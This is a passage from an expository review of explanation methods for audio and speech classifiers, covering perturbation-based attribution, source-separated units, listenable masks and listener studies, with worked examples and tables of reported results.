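$$\tau=\frac{\Delta\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf d}{\lVert\mathbf d\rVert^2},\qquad d_\perp=\lVert\Delta\mathbf v-\tau\,\mathbf d\rVert$$

An invented example with two classes, dog and siren, shows each step:

| Version of the clip | Dog logit | Siren logit |
|---|---|---|
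| Fully filled | −4 | −3 |
| Half filled | −1 | 1 |
| Original | 2 | −3 |

1. The line from the fully filled clip to the original is **d** = (6, 0), because only the dog logit differs.
2. The half-filled clip differs from the fully filled one by Δ**v** = (3, 4).
3. Its position along the line is τ = (3 × 6 + 4 × 0)/36 = 0.5, exactly halfway.
4. Subtracting that part, (3, 0), leaves (0, 4), so the sideways distance *d*<sub>⊥</sub> is 4.
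5. The whole change has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the sideways part is 4/5, or 80%.

When half the clip is restored, half the evidence for a dog returns, as expected. But the probability of a siren also jumps from 5% to 73%, although the model detects no siren in either the original or the fully filled clip. LIME, SHAP and similar methods track only one class, so they can't detect this change when scoring the dog output.

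In the real data, the sideways part averaged between 41% and 77% of the total change, depending on the model and filler. The two parts are the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side is the total change, so their percentages don't add up to 100%. In the example, the part along the line is 60% of the total length and the sideways part is 80%. When the sideways part is 41%, the part along the line is about 91%, and when the sideways part is 77%, the part along the line is about 64%.

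The filler also isn't always the cause of sideways change. If a clip has a barking dog followed by music, a copy that keeps only the bark should restore the dog output but not the music output, so it falls to the side of the line even with a perfect filler. Comparing the two versions of PANNs gives better evidence that fillers contribute. Training with SpecAugment greatly reduced the sideways change in heavily masked clips with zero filler, but made little difference with the other two fillers. The study did not measure how much the sideways change distorts any particular attribution score.

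The way a method weights its copies of a clip affects how exposed it is to the sideways change. For AST, the change generally shrank as more of the original clip remained, which favours LIME because it gives more weight to copies that keep more of the clip. For PANNs, the change peaked when about half the clip remained, which favours KernelSHAP because it gives those copies little weight.

García-Peguinho and colleagues think a correction may be possible where the sideways change follows a regular pattern. They measured how many directions it effectively occupies with

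$$\text{PR}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If all the variation were in one direction, PR would be 1, and if it were spread evenly over every possible direction, it would be 526. For PANNs without SpecAugment and with zero filler, it was 8.4. The main direction stayed nearly the same however much of the clip remained, and it accounted for 32% of the variation. A correction could in principle estimate these few directions and subtract them from the outputs.

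The prospects for a correction are worse for PANNs with SpecAugment, especially with noise as the filler, where the main direction shifts as more of the clip is filled. AST has a steady main direction but spreads its variation over 13 to 19 dimensions. García-Peguinho and colleagues have not built a correction. Testing one would be awkward because the usual faithfulness tests also remove parts of the input, so their results depend on a filler too.

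### A benchmark with nearly perfect scores

Similar methods can be almost perfect, which is surprising given these results. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, tested whether explanations could find events whose times were known. The events were the word "little" in recorded speech, bass-drum hits in sequences of drum sounds, and speech, music or dogs in everyday recordings.

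They cut each recording into 100-millisecond segments and made 3,000 copies, each with 20% to 40% of the sound removed in stretches of up to half a second. They filled the gaps with zeros or noise and fitted one of three surrogates: an ordinary linear formula, a version of KernelSHAP, or a random forest. They measured success by the AUC, which here is the chance that a segment from inside the event scores higher than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

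For the word "little", every combination of surrogate and filler scored almost 1. Scores for the other events were lower but well above 0.5. A drum hit is loudest at the start and then fades, so part of the marked time may be irrelevant to the model. When the researchers counted only the first quarter of a second of each hit, the best method's score rose to nearly 1.

The random forest was the best surrogate for every kind of event, probably because segments interact in ways that a linear formula can't represent. Its scores measure how much each segment helps to predict the output but, unlike LIME's, don't show whether the segment raises or lowers it. The best filler was noise for the drums and zeros for the everyday recordings.

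Bolaños and colleagues also dropped KernelSHAP's rule that the surrogate must match the model exactly when everything is missing, because the rule made the explanations much worse. This fits the finding that a clip with every part replaced by filler is still a sound with a label. Dropping the rule gives better rankings, but the scores no longer add up exactly as Lundberg and Lee's theory requires.

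The method also found a fault that the researchers had introduced deliberately. They added coughs to the happy recordings in an emotion data set and trained a model on the altered data. On recordings with added coughs, the explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

### Why the results differ

The main difference from the adversarial test is what the explanations had to find. A spoken word, a drum hit or a cough is a distinct sound, and replacing it with silence or noise removes most of the evidence for it. An adversarial change is tiny, often spread out, and mixed with music that also affects the answer. In Praher and colleagues' drawings, LIME likewise found the large marks but often missed the subtle ones.

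The choice of clips also made the benchmark easier. Bolaños and colleagues only used recordings that contained the event and that the model classified correctly, and for everyday sounds they kept the half with the highest scores. This left between 44 and 71 recordings for each kind of event. Excluding wrong answers was reasonable because the model may have relied on something outside the event, which would make the marked times useless as a reference. But people often most want explanations for wrong answers, the only kind Praher and colleagues tested.

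The two studies also measured success differently. An explanation can get a high AUC by ranking most of the event's segments above the rest, even if one of its top three is wrong. It passes the adversarial test only if a few blocks reproduce the changed answer. A stricter criterion can lower the score considerably. In the 2020 test with spliced vocals, SoundLIME with the average filler found at least two of three slices in 84% of excerpts but all three in only 34%.

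Finally, the benchmark assumes that a model relies on any event it detects correctly. This is plausible for the word "little", but the decision tree shows that a correct answer can have another cause. The adversarial test doesn't need the assumption, because the researchers confirmed each cause by changing the input. The usual faithfulness test, which removes the top segments, didn't resolve the doubt about the benchmark, because on the drum recordings it ranked KernelSHAP first, whereas AUC ranked it last.

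Together, the tests support using time slices to locate a distinct sound that a model depends on. They give much less reason to trust the exact order of the top few blocks, or an explanation of an error with a subtle cause.

### Finding the sound without understanding it

Even a correctly located sound may not explain a model's answer. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested five audio-language models, which answer written questions about recordings. They built ten-second scenes from separate sounds, so they knew when each sound occurred, and asked yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. They divided each scene into 20 half-second windows and replaced windows with zeros to estimate each window's Shapley value for the model's answer.

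Morais and colleagues counted an explanation as grounded if the relevant sounds had a higher average score per window than the scene as a whole. Explanations passed this test for 67% to 73% of wrong answers and 69% to 73% of all answers, so passing it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The five models' accuracy ranged from 55% to 78%, but the relevant sounds received a similar share of the total score in all of them.

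The threshold for grounding was low, and the estimates for individual questions were rough because the researchers used only about five random orders of the windows for each. They therefore drew conclusions only from averages over thousands of questions, which suggest that the models often detect the bark and the slam but fail to work out which came first. A score for each half-second can show that both sounds affected the answer, but not how the model compared them.

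## Audio: explanations that are heard instead of seen

Most explanations of audio models are still pictures or numbers, as *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) notes. A listenable explanation lets the user play the part of the recording that mattered for the model's output instead of reading a plot. In Jeyakumar and colleagues' comparison, people watched highlighted slices of a waveform while the whole recording played, so they never heard the important part alone. Mishra and colleagues turned SoundLIME's top blocks back into sound, but each block contains pieces of everything that was playing at the time.

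### Why blocks suit sound badly

In *audioLIME*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) explain that methods that cut up photographs don't work well on spectrograms, partly because sounds add together instead of hiding each other. A dog in front of a sofa covers part of it, so each pixel belongs to one object, but a single point of a spectrogram can belong to both a voice and a guitar.

The other reason is that one sound may be scattered over the picture. A voice singing a note at 200 hertz also produces energy at 400, 600 and 800 hertz and so on, which appears as separate stripes. A guitar note at 300 hertz also has stripes at 600 and 900. A block from 500 to 700 hertz would contain one stripe from each note and miss the rest. A high score for that block could be due to the voice or the guitar, and someone who plays the block will hear a thin tone that resembles neither.

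### Separated instruments as units

audioLIME therefore uses source separation, which splits a recording into estimates of the sounds mixed in it. A separation program produces *C* sources, such as piano, drums, vocals and bass. audioLIME can also cut each source into τ slices of time, which gives *C* × τ units. To build a perturbed copy, it adds up the units that the list of ones and zeros keeps:

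$$x_{z'}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{\tau}z'_{c,k}\,s_{c,k}$$

Here *s<sub>c,k</sub>* is the sound of source *c* during slice *k*. With the four sources above and a single slice, the list (0, 1, 0, 1) gives a mix of drums and bass only. The rest is ordinary LIME, except that the user listens to the units with the highest scores.

This way of removing a unit needs no filler. If audioLIME removes the piano, the other instruments keep playing, and a listener would still recognise the song. A stretch of the recording becomes silent only if the copy leaves out every source playing at that moment. The copies are therefore closer to real music than a spectrogram with rectangular holes, although separation can add distortions.

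Haunschmid and colleagues tested audioLIME on two music taggers, models that label songs with tags such as "rock" or "female vocalist". The first takes as input a spectrogram of 29 seconds of music, and the second a waveform of 3.69 seconds. They picked 100 songs, 20 for each of the tags rock, pop, alternative, indie and electronic. For each song they made three explanations of the first tagger and 16 of the second, each with 16,384 perturbed copies. They then gave each tagger only the top *k* units and checked whether it still chose the same tag.

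Both taggers repeated their original tag more often with audioLIME's top units than with SoundLIME's, or with *k* units picked at random from those that audioLIME had scored positively. The comparison with random picks is more informative because both sets of units come from the same separated sources. SoundLIME's units have a different shape, and the test counts units rather than the amount of sound in them, which gives an advantage to the method with larger units.

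Haunschmid and colleagues also played some of the explanations. For a song tagged "female vocalist", the top three units contained a woman's singing, and for one tagged "rock" they contained driving drums and a distorted guitar. These explanations are plausible, but a person would expect them whether or not the tagger relied on those sounds.

### A false cue that audioLIME found

A stronger test used a model with a known fault. In *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020), the same three researchers trained networks to tell guitar clips from piano clips, mixing the clips from separate instrument tracks so that drums accompanied every guitar and no piano. On new clips mixed in the same way, the networks were 99.9% accurate. When the researchers paired the drums with the piano instead, accuracy fell to 12.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the networks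 had evidently learned to rely on the drums.

When the networks labeled these swapped clips "guitar", audioLIME ranked the drums first more than 99% of the time. The results were similar whether the units came from separation programs or the original instrument tracks. With untrained networks, the top-ranked instrument varied at random, as it should.

These experiments used four to six sources and did not divide the clips by time, so each clip had at most 64 combinations. Running them all removed the random variation between runs that affected SoundLIME.

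The false cue was an entire instrument, though, so it matched one of audioLIME's units exactly, and real faults may be narrower. In 478 three-second snippets from six hip-hop songs, vocals mattered most to a tagger's "hip-hop" score, but the explanations couldn't show whether the tagger responded to the rhythm, the tone or something else about the voice. Haunschmid and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation. Praher and colleagues used blocks in their test with subtle changes, so their poor results don't show how separated sources would have performed.

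Some faults are also inaudible. Haunschmid and colleagues mention a music-genre classifier that benefited from information below 20 hertz, which people can't hear. Playing the important part of the recording would not reveal this, but a spectrogram could.

### Depending on the separator

audioLIME can only score the sources that its separation program knows. One of the programs in these experiments, Spleeter, produced vocals, drums, bass, piano and "other", so a guitar and a violin would share a unit. Separation is also imperfect. If some of the singing leaks into the drum track, the drums may get credit for the voice. A user might notice this by ear, which is an advantage over a bar chart labelled "drums".

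The problem is worse outside music, because there is no standard list of sources for a street or a kitchen. *Listen to Interpret* (2022) left audioLIME out of its tests on environmental sounds for this reason. *SAM Audio* (2025) presents a more flexible separator that accepts a written description of the sound to extract, so an analyst could ask for a siren or a barking dog. But the analyst would have to think of each sound first, and an explanation is often most useful when it reveals a cue that nobody thought of. If the audio left after separation got a high score, the analyst would at least know that their list of sounds was incomplete.

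### Adding the lyrics

*MusicLIME* (2024) extends the method to models that use both a song's sound and its lyrics. It separates the recording into four parts (vocals, drums, bass and other instruments) and cuts each into ten slices, which gives 40 audio units. Each word of the lyrics is another unit. A single linear surrogate, fitted to 5,000 perturbed copies of the song, scores all the units together, so a user can compare the score of a word with that of a drum slice.

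The researchers applied it to a model that sorts songs into nine genres. They averaged the size of each unit's scores over many songs to see what mattered for a genre as a whole. Lyrics dominated for hip hop and audio for punk, while neither dominated for pop. This agrees with what people know about the genres, but the paper did not test faithfulness by removing the top units. The models' accuracy gives some indirect support:

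| Task | Lyrics only | Audio only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 45.1% | 53.8% | 57.3% |
| Emotion | 32.3% | 48.3% | 48.5% |

Adding lyrics hardly improved the recognition of emotions, and MusicLIME's explanations for emotions also consisted mostly of audio units.

*MusicLIME* uses a linear surrogate, so its explanations can only compare the separate contributions of sound and lyrics, although it describes them as showing how the two interact. The units also overlap, because deleting a word from the written lyrics doesn't remove it from the singing. If the model can detect the word in the recording, the score for the written word will understate the word's importance.

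Even a clearly named source can cover very different sounds. The researchers tried a second way of averaging, which gives lower scores to units that matter for many genres. This was unfair to audio, because "vocals" can mean gentle singing in one genre and screaming in another, while a word such as "street" varies much less from song to song.

### Learning which sounds to play

Other methods train a second network to extract the relevant sound instead of using a fixed list of units. *Listen to Interpret* introduced one of these, L2I, which first learns a dictionary of about 100 recurring sound patterns from the training recordings. A small network then takes the classifier's internal activations as input, estimates which patterns mattered for the prediction, and rebuilds a sound from those patterns.

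L-MAC, by Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, doesn't need the dictionary. Its network, called a decoder, produces a mask that keeps or removes each point of the spectrogram. Training minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal L\bigl(f(M\odot X),y\bigr)-\lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal L\bigl(f((1-M)\odot X),y\bigr)+R(M)$$

*X* is the spectrogram, *M* is the mask, and ⊙ multiplies them point by point. The label *y* is the classifier's own prediction, even if it is wrong. The loss $\mathcal L$ is cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier *f* gives *y* a high probability. The first term therefore favors masks that keep enough sound for the classifier to make the same prediction, and the second favors masks that leave little evidence for that prediction in the rest of the recording. *R* keeps the mask small.

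L-MAC converts the masked spectrogram to sound using the phase of the original recording. Phase describes where each wave is in its cycle, which a spectrogram of energy leaves out. Using the phase of the full mixture can distort the extracted sound. *LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding a source-separation network that works directly on the waveform and is trained with nearly the same loss as L-MAC.

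Like LIME, these methods remove parts of the input and rerun the classifier, but only while training the decoder, not for each new explanation. They also need access to the classifier's internals, and they return one extracted sound instead of a score for each part.

### How faithful are the extracted sounds?

Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on a classifier for 50 everyday sounds, and Mancini and colleagues tested LMAC-TD on the same kind of classifier. The table shows results for recordings that mix two sounds. The last column gives the average fall in the classifier's output for its chosen class when the extracted sound is missing:

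| Method | Classifier repeats its answer on the extracted sound | Classifier is more confident than on the original | Fall in output without the extracted sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMAC-TD | 87% | 59.5% | 0.41 |
| L-MAC | 81% | 60.6% | 0.39 |
| L2I | 35% | 5.0% | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 14% | 0.0% | 0.07 |

Neither paper includes SoundLIME or audioLIME in the comparison, so the table doesn't show whether learned masks are better than scores for well-chosen units.

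Mixtures allow a safer comparison of LMAC-TD and L-MAC than recordings like those in training. On the training-like recordings, LMAC-TD looks twice as faithful, with 91% of answers repeated compared with 42% for L-MAC, but the older methods' figures may be on a different scale from LMAC-TD's. The figures for L-MAC and other older methods are often about half their values on mixtures. This is true even of a measure of how evenly an explanation spreads over the spectrogram, which has no obvious reason to halve.

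A more basic objection is that these measures closely resemble the training loss. A decoder trained to make the classifier confident will naturally score well on tests of that confidence. Trinh and colleagues found the same kind of advantage in tests for text. It is also odd that the classifier was more confident on the explanation than on the original recording in about 60% of these mixtures. Removing a distracting sound could cause this, but so could a mask that strengthens evidence the classifier had barely used.

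Paissan and colleagues ran two further checks that don't depend on the original classifier's confidence. In one, they removed the points L-MAC ranked highest and trained a new classifier on what was left. The new classifier's accuracy fell faster than when they removed points at random, so L-MAC had found parts useful for the task. In the other, they replaced the original classifier's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. L-MAC's explanations soon changed, as they should if they depend on what the classifier has learned, while Grad-CAM's hardly did.

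Mancini and colleagues' experiments suggest that a network could also do well by separating sounds without following the classifier closely. LMAC-TD's mask network receives a blend of the classifier's activations and the encoded recording. One version received only the recording, though it still learned from the classifier's responses during training. The classifier repeated its answer on 82% of the sounds this version extracted. One sound in each mixture was louder than the other, so extracting the louder one may often be enough to preserve the classifier's answer.

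### What listeners rated

Paissan and colleagues asked 15 people to rate explanations from 0 to 100. Each person heard nine mixed recordings, four from L2I's website and five that the researchers had made and picked at random. The participants saw the predicted class and judged how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with it. The instructions also told them to consider the audio quality. These were the average ratings:

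| Method | Recordings from L2I's website | New mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| L2I | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 |
| L-MAC, fine-tuned | 63.7 | 67.2 |

People liked L-MAC's explanations better than L2I's, but the question they were asked doesn't test whether they understood the classifier. If the screen shows "dog", a clean recording of the dog will get a high rating even if the classifier relied on something else. A good sound-separation program could get high ratings without any connection to the classifier.

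Fine-tuning encourages the extracted sound to stay closer to the original recording. The researchers applied it only to clips whose masks already resembled the original. Listeners rated the fine-tuned explanations higher on both sets of recordings, but these explanations were less faithful. On the mixtures in the faithfulness test, the classifier repeated its answer on 74% of them, compared with 81% without fine-tuning.

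In a similar study of LMAC-TD, 19 people rated nine recordings on the same two criteria and preferred its main versions to L-MAC. In *Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (2023), a preference study with 22 people compared another method with L2I. In *Listen to Interpret*, 15 people compared L2I with SoundLIME on recordings of street noise, rating L2I higher for music, dogs and alert signals, and SoundLIME higher for machinery impacts.

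The street-noise study used only recordings in which the predicted class was correct and audible, so listeners never had to make sense of a wrong prediction. The researchers tested faithfulness separately.

### A detector that plays what it measured

Shoda, Louhi Kasahara and colleagues (2026), in *AnomSep*, point out that a classifier may not repeat its prediction when given the extracted sound. In their faithfulness results on mixtures, the classifier's prediction changed for about one in five of L-MAC's explanations. A person who hears a dog in one of those explanations may be hearing something the classifier would not classify as a dog.

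AnomSep avoids the mismatch by calculating its decision from the sound it plays. It is a detector for security monitoring that looks for sounds unlike the normal ones in a particular place. It first learns a dictionary *W* of normal sounds, then approximates the spectrogram of a new recording as

$$|X|\approx WH+R$$

*WH* is the part that the dictionary can reproduce, and the remainder *R* is a first estimate of the abnormal sound. Normal voices often leak into this remainder because they vary too much for a small dictionary. A neural network adapted from SAM Audio therefore refines both parts. The anomaly score is the average energy of the refined abnormal sound *a*(*t*) over its *T* values:

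$$s=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a(t)^2$$

If the score reaches a threshold, the system raises an alarm, and a guard can play the sound that produced the score. This last step is simple enough to state exactly, so no surrogate model is needed to approximate the detector. The guard still can't tell why the neural network treated a sound as abnormal. The network also generates the waveform from a compressed code, so what the guard hears may differ from what was in the recording.

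Shoda and colleagues tested AnomSep on recordings from an airport, a metro station and a public square, half of them with an added sound such as a scream or breaking glass. It was right 89% to 92% of the time, about the same as the better of two detectors that give only a score. Unmodified SAM Audio, given the prompt "Background noise", did no better than guessing. On real street recordings with naturally overlapping sounds, AnomSep's accuracy fell to 69%, compared with 67% for the better score-only detector.

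An automatic system rated the quality of the separated sounds. Shoda and colleagues did not test whether guards can use these sounds to recognise false alarms, which is the purpose of the design.

### Guessing the model's answer by ear

The study that introduced AudioMNIST, a collection of 30,000 recordings of spoken English digits, tested whether people could use explanations to predict a model's output. Forty members of the researchers' own department guessed the output for 20 clips, using an explanation they could hear, an explanation they could see, or the plain signal.

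The scores came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which doesn't remove anything from the input. The study therefore tests how the scores are presented, but not whether perturbation produces good scores for audio.

It measured people's guesses by informedness and markedness. For one possible answer *c*, such as "seven", these are

$$\text{informedness}=P(\text{guess }c\mid\text{model }c)-P(\text{guess }c\mid\text{model not }c)$$

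$$\text{markedness}=P(\text{model }c\mid\text{guess }c)-P(\text{model }c\mid\text{guess not }c)$$

Informedness measures how much more often people guess "seven" when the model answered "seven" than when it didn't. Markedness measures how much more likely the model is to have answered "seven" when people guess "seven" than when they don't. Both are 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for random ones, and averaging each one over the possible answers gives an overall figure.

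On clips that the model got wrong, people did better with heard explanations than with seen ones. But heard explanations reached only 0.12 for informedness and 0.10 for markedness. An invented example shows how weak this is. Suppose the model answers "seven" for 100 out of 1,000 clips, and people guess "seven" for 123 clips, of which 23 match:

| | Model answered "seven" | Model answered something else |
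|---|---|---|
| Person guessed "seven" | 23 | 100 |
| Person guessed something else | 77 | 800 |

Informedness is 23/100 − 100/900, or about 0.12, and markedness is 23/123 − 77/877, or about 0.10. These people missed 77% of the model's sevens, and when they guessed "seven" they were wrong 81% of the time.

On clips that the model got right, people guessed the model's answer more accurately from the plain recording than from the explanation. Anyone who recognises the spoken digit in such a clip knows the model's answer, and an explanation can only make the digit harder to hear. When the model is wrong, the plain recording leads people to guess the spoken digit instead of the model's answer.

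In ordinary use, people don't know whether the model is right. If it is usually right, they will predict its answers best by listening to the recording and ignoring the explanation. They would need the explanation to predict the model's errors, but it helped only slightly with those.

The AudioMNIST researchers concluded that heard explanations are easier to interpret than seen ones. Their result on errors supports this but doesn't show that heard explanations are good enough to rely on. The participants may have known more about such models than most users would. The study did not test explanations made from larger units, such as whole words or separated instruments, which might have been easier to understand than LRP scores turned into sound.

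### Listening to many explanations at once

A single explanation may not reveal a fault that becomes clear over dozens of clips, but listening to dozens takes time. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, use models in place of human listeners. They score short segments as in the earlier benchmark and silence everything outside the top-scoring tenth. Six audio-language models describe what is left of each clip. A text model then summarises the descriptions of 30 clips per class as a few recurring sounds and keeps those on which at least three of the six models agree.

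To test this, the researchers trained five classifiers on recordings in which one class always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. Four of the classifiers did significantly worse without the second sound, which showed that they relied on it. The summaries named the sound for three of these four (laughter, male speech and speaking). The fourth relied on wind to recognise birds, and its summary described the sound only as "continuous sound", though a person could play the clips to find out more. The fifth classifier did not rely on the added sound of a clock, and its summary correctly left clocks out.

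The audio-language models also misidentified some fragments. They described applause as an explosion and a small dog's high-pitched bark as sneezing. They also reported a beep in several applause clips, which the researchers traced to background music that the method had cut off abruptly. A person who heard only those fragments could easily make the same mistake.

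## Speech: words, phonemes and tone of voice

Speech already contains units people know. Speakers rarely pause between words, but software can estimate where each word starts and ends. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2024) uses the audio of each word as a unit. The models it explains classify recordings without transcribing them first. Two of them recognise what a person wants from a voice assistant, one in English and one in Italian, and a third recognises emotions. How people say something also matters, so the method produces a second set of scores for features such as pitch and speed.

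### Silencing one word at a time

The first step uses WhisperX, a speech recognition program that transcribes the recording and matches each word's phonemes to the sound. Phonemes are the individual sounds of a language, such as the three in "heat". This gives a start and end time for every word. The method then replaces one word's stretch of the waveform with zeros, which keeps the recording the same length, and runs the model again. The word's score is the drop in the probability of the predicted class *k*:

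$$r(x_i)=f(y=k\mid x)-f(y=k\mid x\setminus x_i)$$

Here *x* is the recording and *x* \ *x<sub>i</sub>* is the same recording with word *i* silenced. This is leave-one-out applied to sound instead of text. Pastor and colleagues also tried LIME, with 1,000 copies of each recording.

One of their examples is the command "Turn up the bedroom heat". The model gives three answers for each command and got all three right. These are the leave-one-out scores:

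| Silenced word | Action: increase | Object: heat | Location: bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| up | 0.545 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| the | 0.260 | 0.000 | 0.087 |
| bedroom | 0.139 | 0.014 | 0.997 |
| heat | 0.021 | 0.550 | 0.323 |

Removing "bedroom" lowers the probability of the right location by 0.997, almost to zero. The highest score in each column belongs to the word most people would pick. Other scores are harder to explain. For example, "the" matters slightly more than "Turn" for the action, perhaps because the model reacts to a sudden gap in the middle of the sentence. The scores are not shares of the prediction, since those for the action add up to 1.215.

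### Changing the voice

For the second set of scores, Pastor and colleagues alter the whole recording several times and average the drops in probability:

$$r(x,p)=\frac{1}{|\tilde X_p|}\sum_{\tilde x\in\tilde X_p}\bigl[f(y=k\mid x)-f(y=k\mid\tilde x)\bigr]$$

*p* is a feature such as pitch, and the set $\tilde X_p$ contains the altered recordings. The method shifts the pitch by up to five semitones in either direction, shortens or lengthens the recording by up to 45%, adds white noise at 11 levels, and simulates the echo of rooms of five sizes. For the bedroom command, the average drops were:

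| Prediction | Faster | Slower | Lower pitch | Higher pitch | Echo | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Object: heat | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

These scores measure how easily a change disrupts the prediction. Noise scores 0.60 because it disrupts the location prediction, probably by drowning out the word. This score doesn't show that the quiet background was evidence for "bedroom".

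When changing the pitch or speed of a recording alters a model's emotion prediction, the cause may be traces left by the audio software rather than the change in tone of voice. In one recording, a laughing speaker says "It's really romantic", and the model predicts "happy" with a probability of 0.95. Lowering the pitch reduces this probability by 0.82 on average, far more than silencing any word does. But a shift of only half a semitone reduces it to 0.33, and so small a shift is unlikely to make a laughing voice sound neutral. In a sad recording, speeding up the speech lowers the probability by an average of 0.97, from 0.98, so even the smallest change, which shortens the recording by 5%, must have removed most of it.

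*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), which tests audio-language models with similar edits, measured such side effects. Changing the speed of speech moved the two intended measures of speed by about 0.8 and 1.0 on a common scale, but it moved measures of loudness by more than 2. Pastor and colleagues used a different tool, so the side effects of their edits may differ in size. A useful control would be to shift the pitch down and back up, which would show how much the processing alone affects the model.

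### Faithful to the model, plausible to people

Pastor and colleagues used two measures to test how faithful the word scores are. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in probability when they silence the top-ranked words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when they keep only those words, so lower is better.

| Prediction | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Leave-one-out | Random scores | Sufficiency: LIME | Leave-one-out | Random scores |
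|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.638 | 0.623 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.483 |
| Object | 0.663 | 0.627 | 0.251 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.447 |
| Location | 0.481 | 0.467 | 0.192 | 0.054 | 0.063 | 0.338 |
| Intent (Italian) | 0.723 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.158 | 0.558 |
| Emotion | 0.484 | 0.507 | 0.274 | 0.264 | 0.310 | 0.454 |

Both methods clearly beat random scores. Their advantage was smallest for emotion, which makes sense if words carry only part of the evidence. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge that these tests, like other removal tests, resemble the methods they evaluate. They did not test whether the scores for pitch, speed and noise were faithful.

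They also asked 35 people from university courses and research laboratories to rate explanations of voice commands. Most had at least moderate experience of machine learning or data science. Each person rated ten LIME explanations in English and ten in Italian on a scale from 1 (not plausible at all) to 4 (very plausible). The average ratings were 3.13 for English and 3.37 for Italian. In a separate comparison, everyone preferred the real scores to random ones.

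The instructions told participants to consider whether the scores matched their expectations and whether they would have given the same explanation themselves. Anyone who speaks English expects "bedroom" to matter for the location, so a person could give that explanation full marks without learning anything about the model. The same person might mark down the score for "the", even if it revealed a real quirk of the model. The study did not test simulatability, for example by asking participants to predict the model's answer to the same command in a noisy room. The ratings also did not cover emotions or tone of voice, where people have less idea what to expect.

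Which display people preferred depended on how many answers it had to cover. They preferred a table of coloured numbers to bar charts for the English commands, which had three answers each, but ranked the two about equally for the Italian commands, which had only one.

### When a word is too coarse a unit

Pastor and colleagues discard the parts of a recording in which nobody says a word, assuming that these don't affect the prediction. This assumption is reasonable for spoken commands but wrong for some deepfake detectors, which distinguish synthetic speech from real speech. In one widely used data set, real recordings have longer silences at the start and end than fake ones. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model given only the length of the opening silence performed well above chance. A word-level explanation could not identify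 this cue, and an explainer that replaces removed parts of a recording with silence might add to it.

SHAP doesn't have to score whole words, so it can show when a detector relies on stretches of a recording without speech. *Explaining deep learning models for spoofing and deepfake detection* (2021) shows one recording in which a detector relied mostly on these stretches, but a single recording can't show that the detector generally does this. *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?* (Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared explanation methods on large data sets and found that they disagreed. It also found that earlier conclusions drawn from a few recordings, about the importance of speech, silence and particular phonemes, did not always hold.

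Background sounds can also affect a model's predictions. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) reports that overlaying even a short non-speech sound on synthetic speech can reduce a leading detector's performance to near chance.

Words are also too coarse when a model responds to pronunciation. Bafna and Wiesner (2025), in *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, studied models that identify which language a person is speaking. One often mistook accented English for the speaker's native language, and for Dutch speakers this accounted for 82.6% of its errors. To test how long the patterns used by the models were, Bafna and Wiesner cut recordings into chunks and reversed the order of the chunks. Reversing quarter-second chunks breaks up longer words and the order of the sentence, yet two of the three models lost less than 6% of their accuracy, so they evidently relied on very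 short patterns. The third model lost 37% on accented speech, and it also coped best with accents in normal recordings.

A reader could not tell from a high score for the word "three" whether such a model had recognised an English word or a "t" in place of the "th".

### Smaller units for speech recognition

Speech recognition adds another difficulty because its output is a whole transcript instead of a class with a probability. In *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023) reduce this output to a yes-or-no result by checking whether the transcript of an altered recording is still close enough to the original transcript. They divide the sound into 32-millisecond frames and look for a small set that is enough to preserve the transcript.

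One study tested LIME and two methods adapted from image classification on 100 recordings and three speech recognisers. The combination the researchers considered the best compromise kept 56% of the frames on average, and another kept 92%. People learn little from such large explanations about which part of a recording mattered.

In *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023), the same researchers asked the narrower question of which part of the sound made a recogniser output a particular phoneme. They used TIMIT, a collection of recordings in which experts have marked when each phoneme occurs. They compared ordinary LIME with two variants that alter only the sound near the phoneme. The variant that divides the sound into time segments was the most reliable, with the right segment among its top three in 96% of cases.

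Some of that may be luck, because three guesses are more likely to include the right answer when there are few options. The test also assumes that a recogniser should rely on the phoneme's own segment. But speakers blend neighbouring sounds, so a recogniser may have good reason to use the sounds on either side, and the test would then count a faithful explanation as a mistake. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness and explainability in automatic speech recognition and speaker verification*, acknowledges that there is no standard ground truth for a correct explanation. It later covers models built around concepts that people can understand, such as a speaker's accent.

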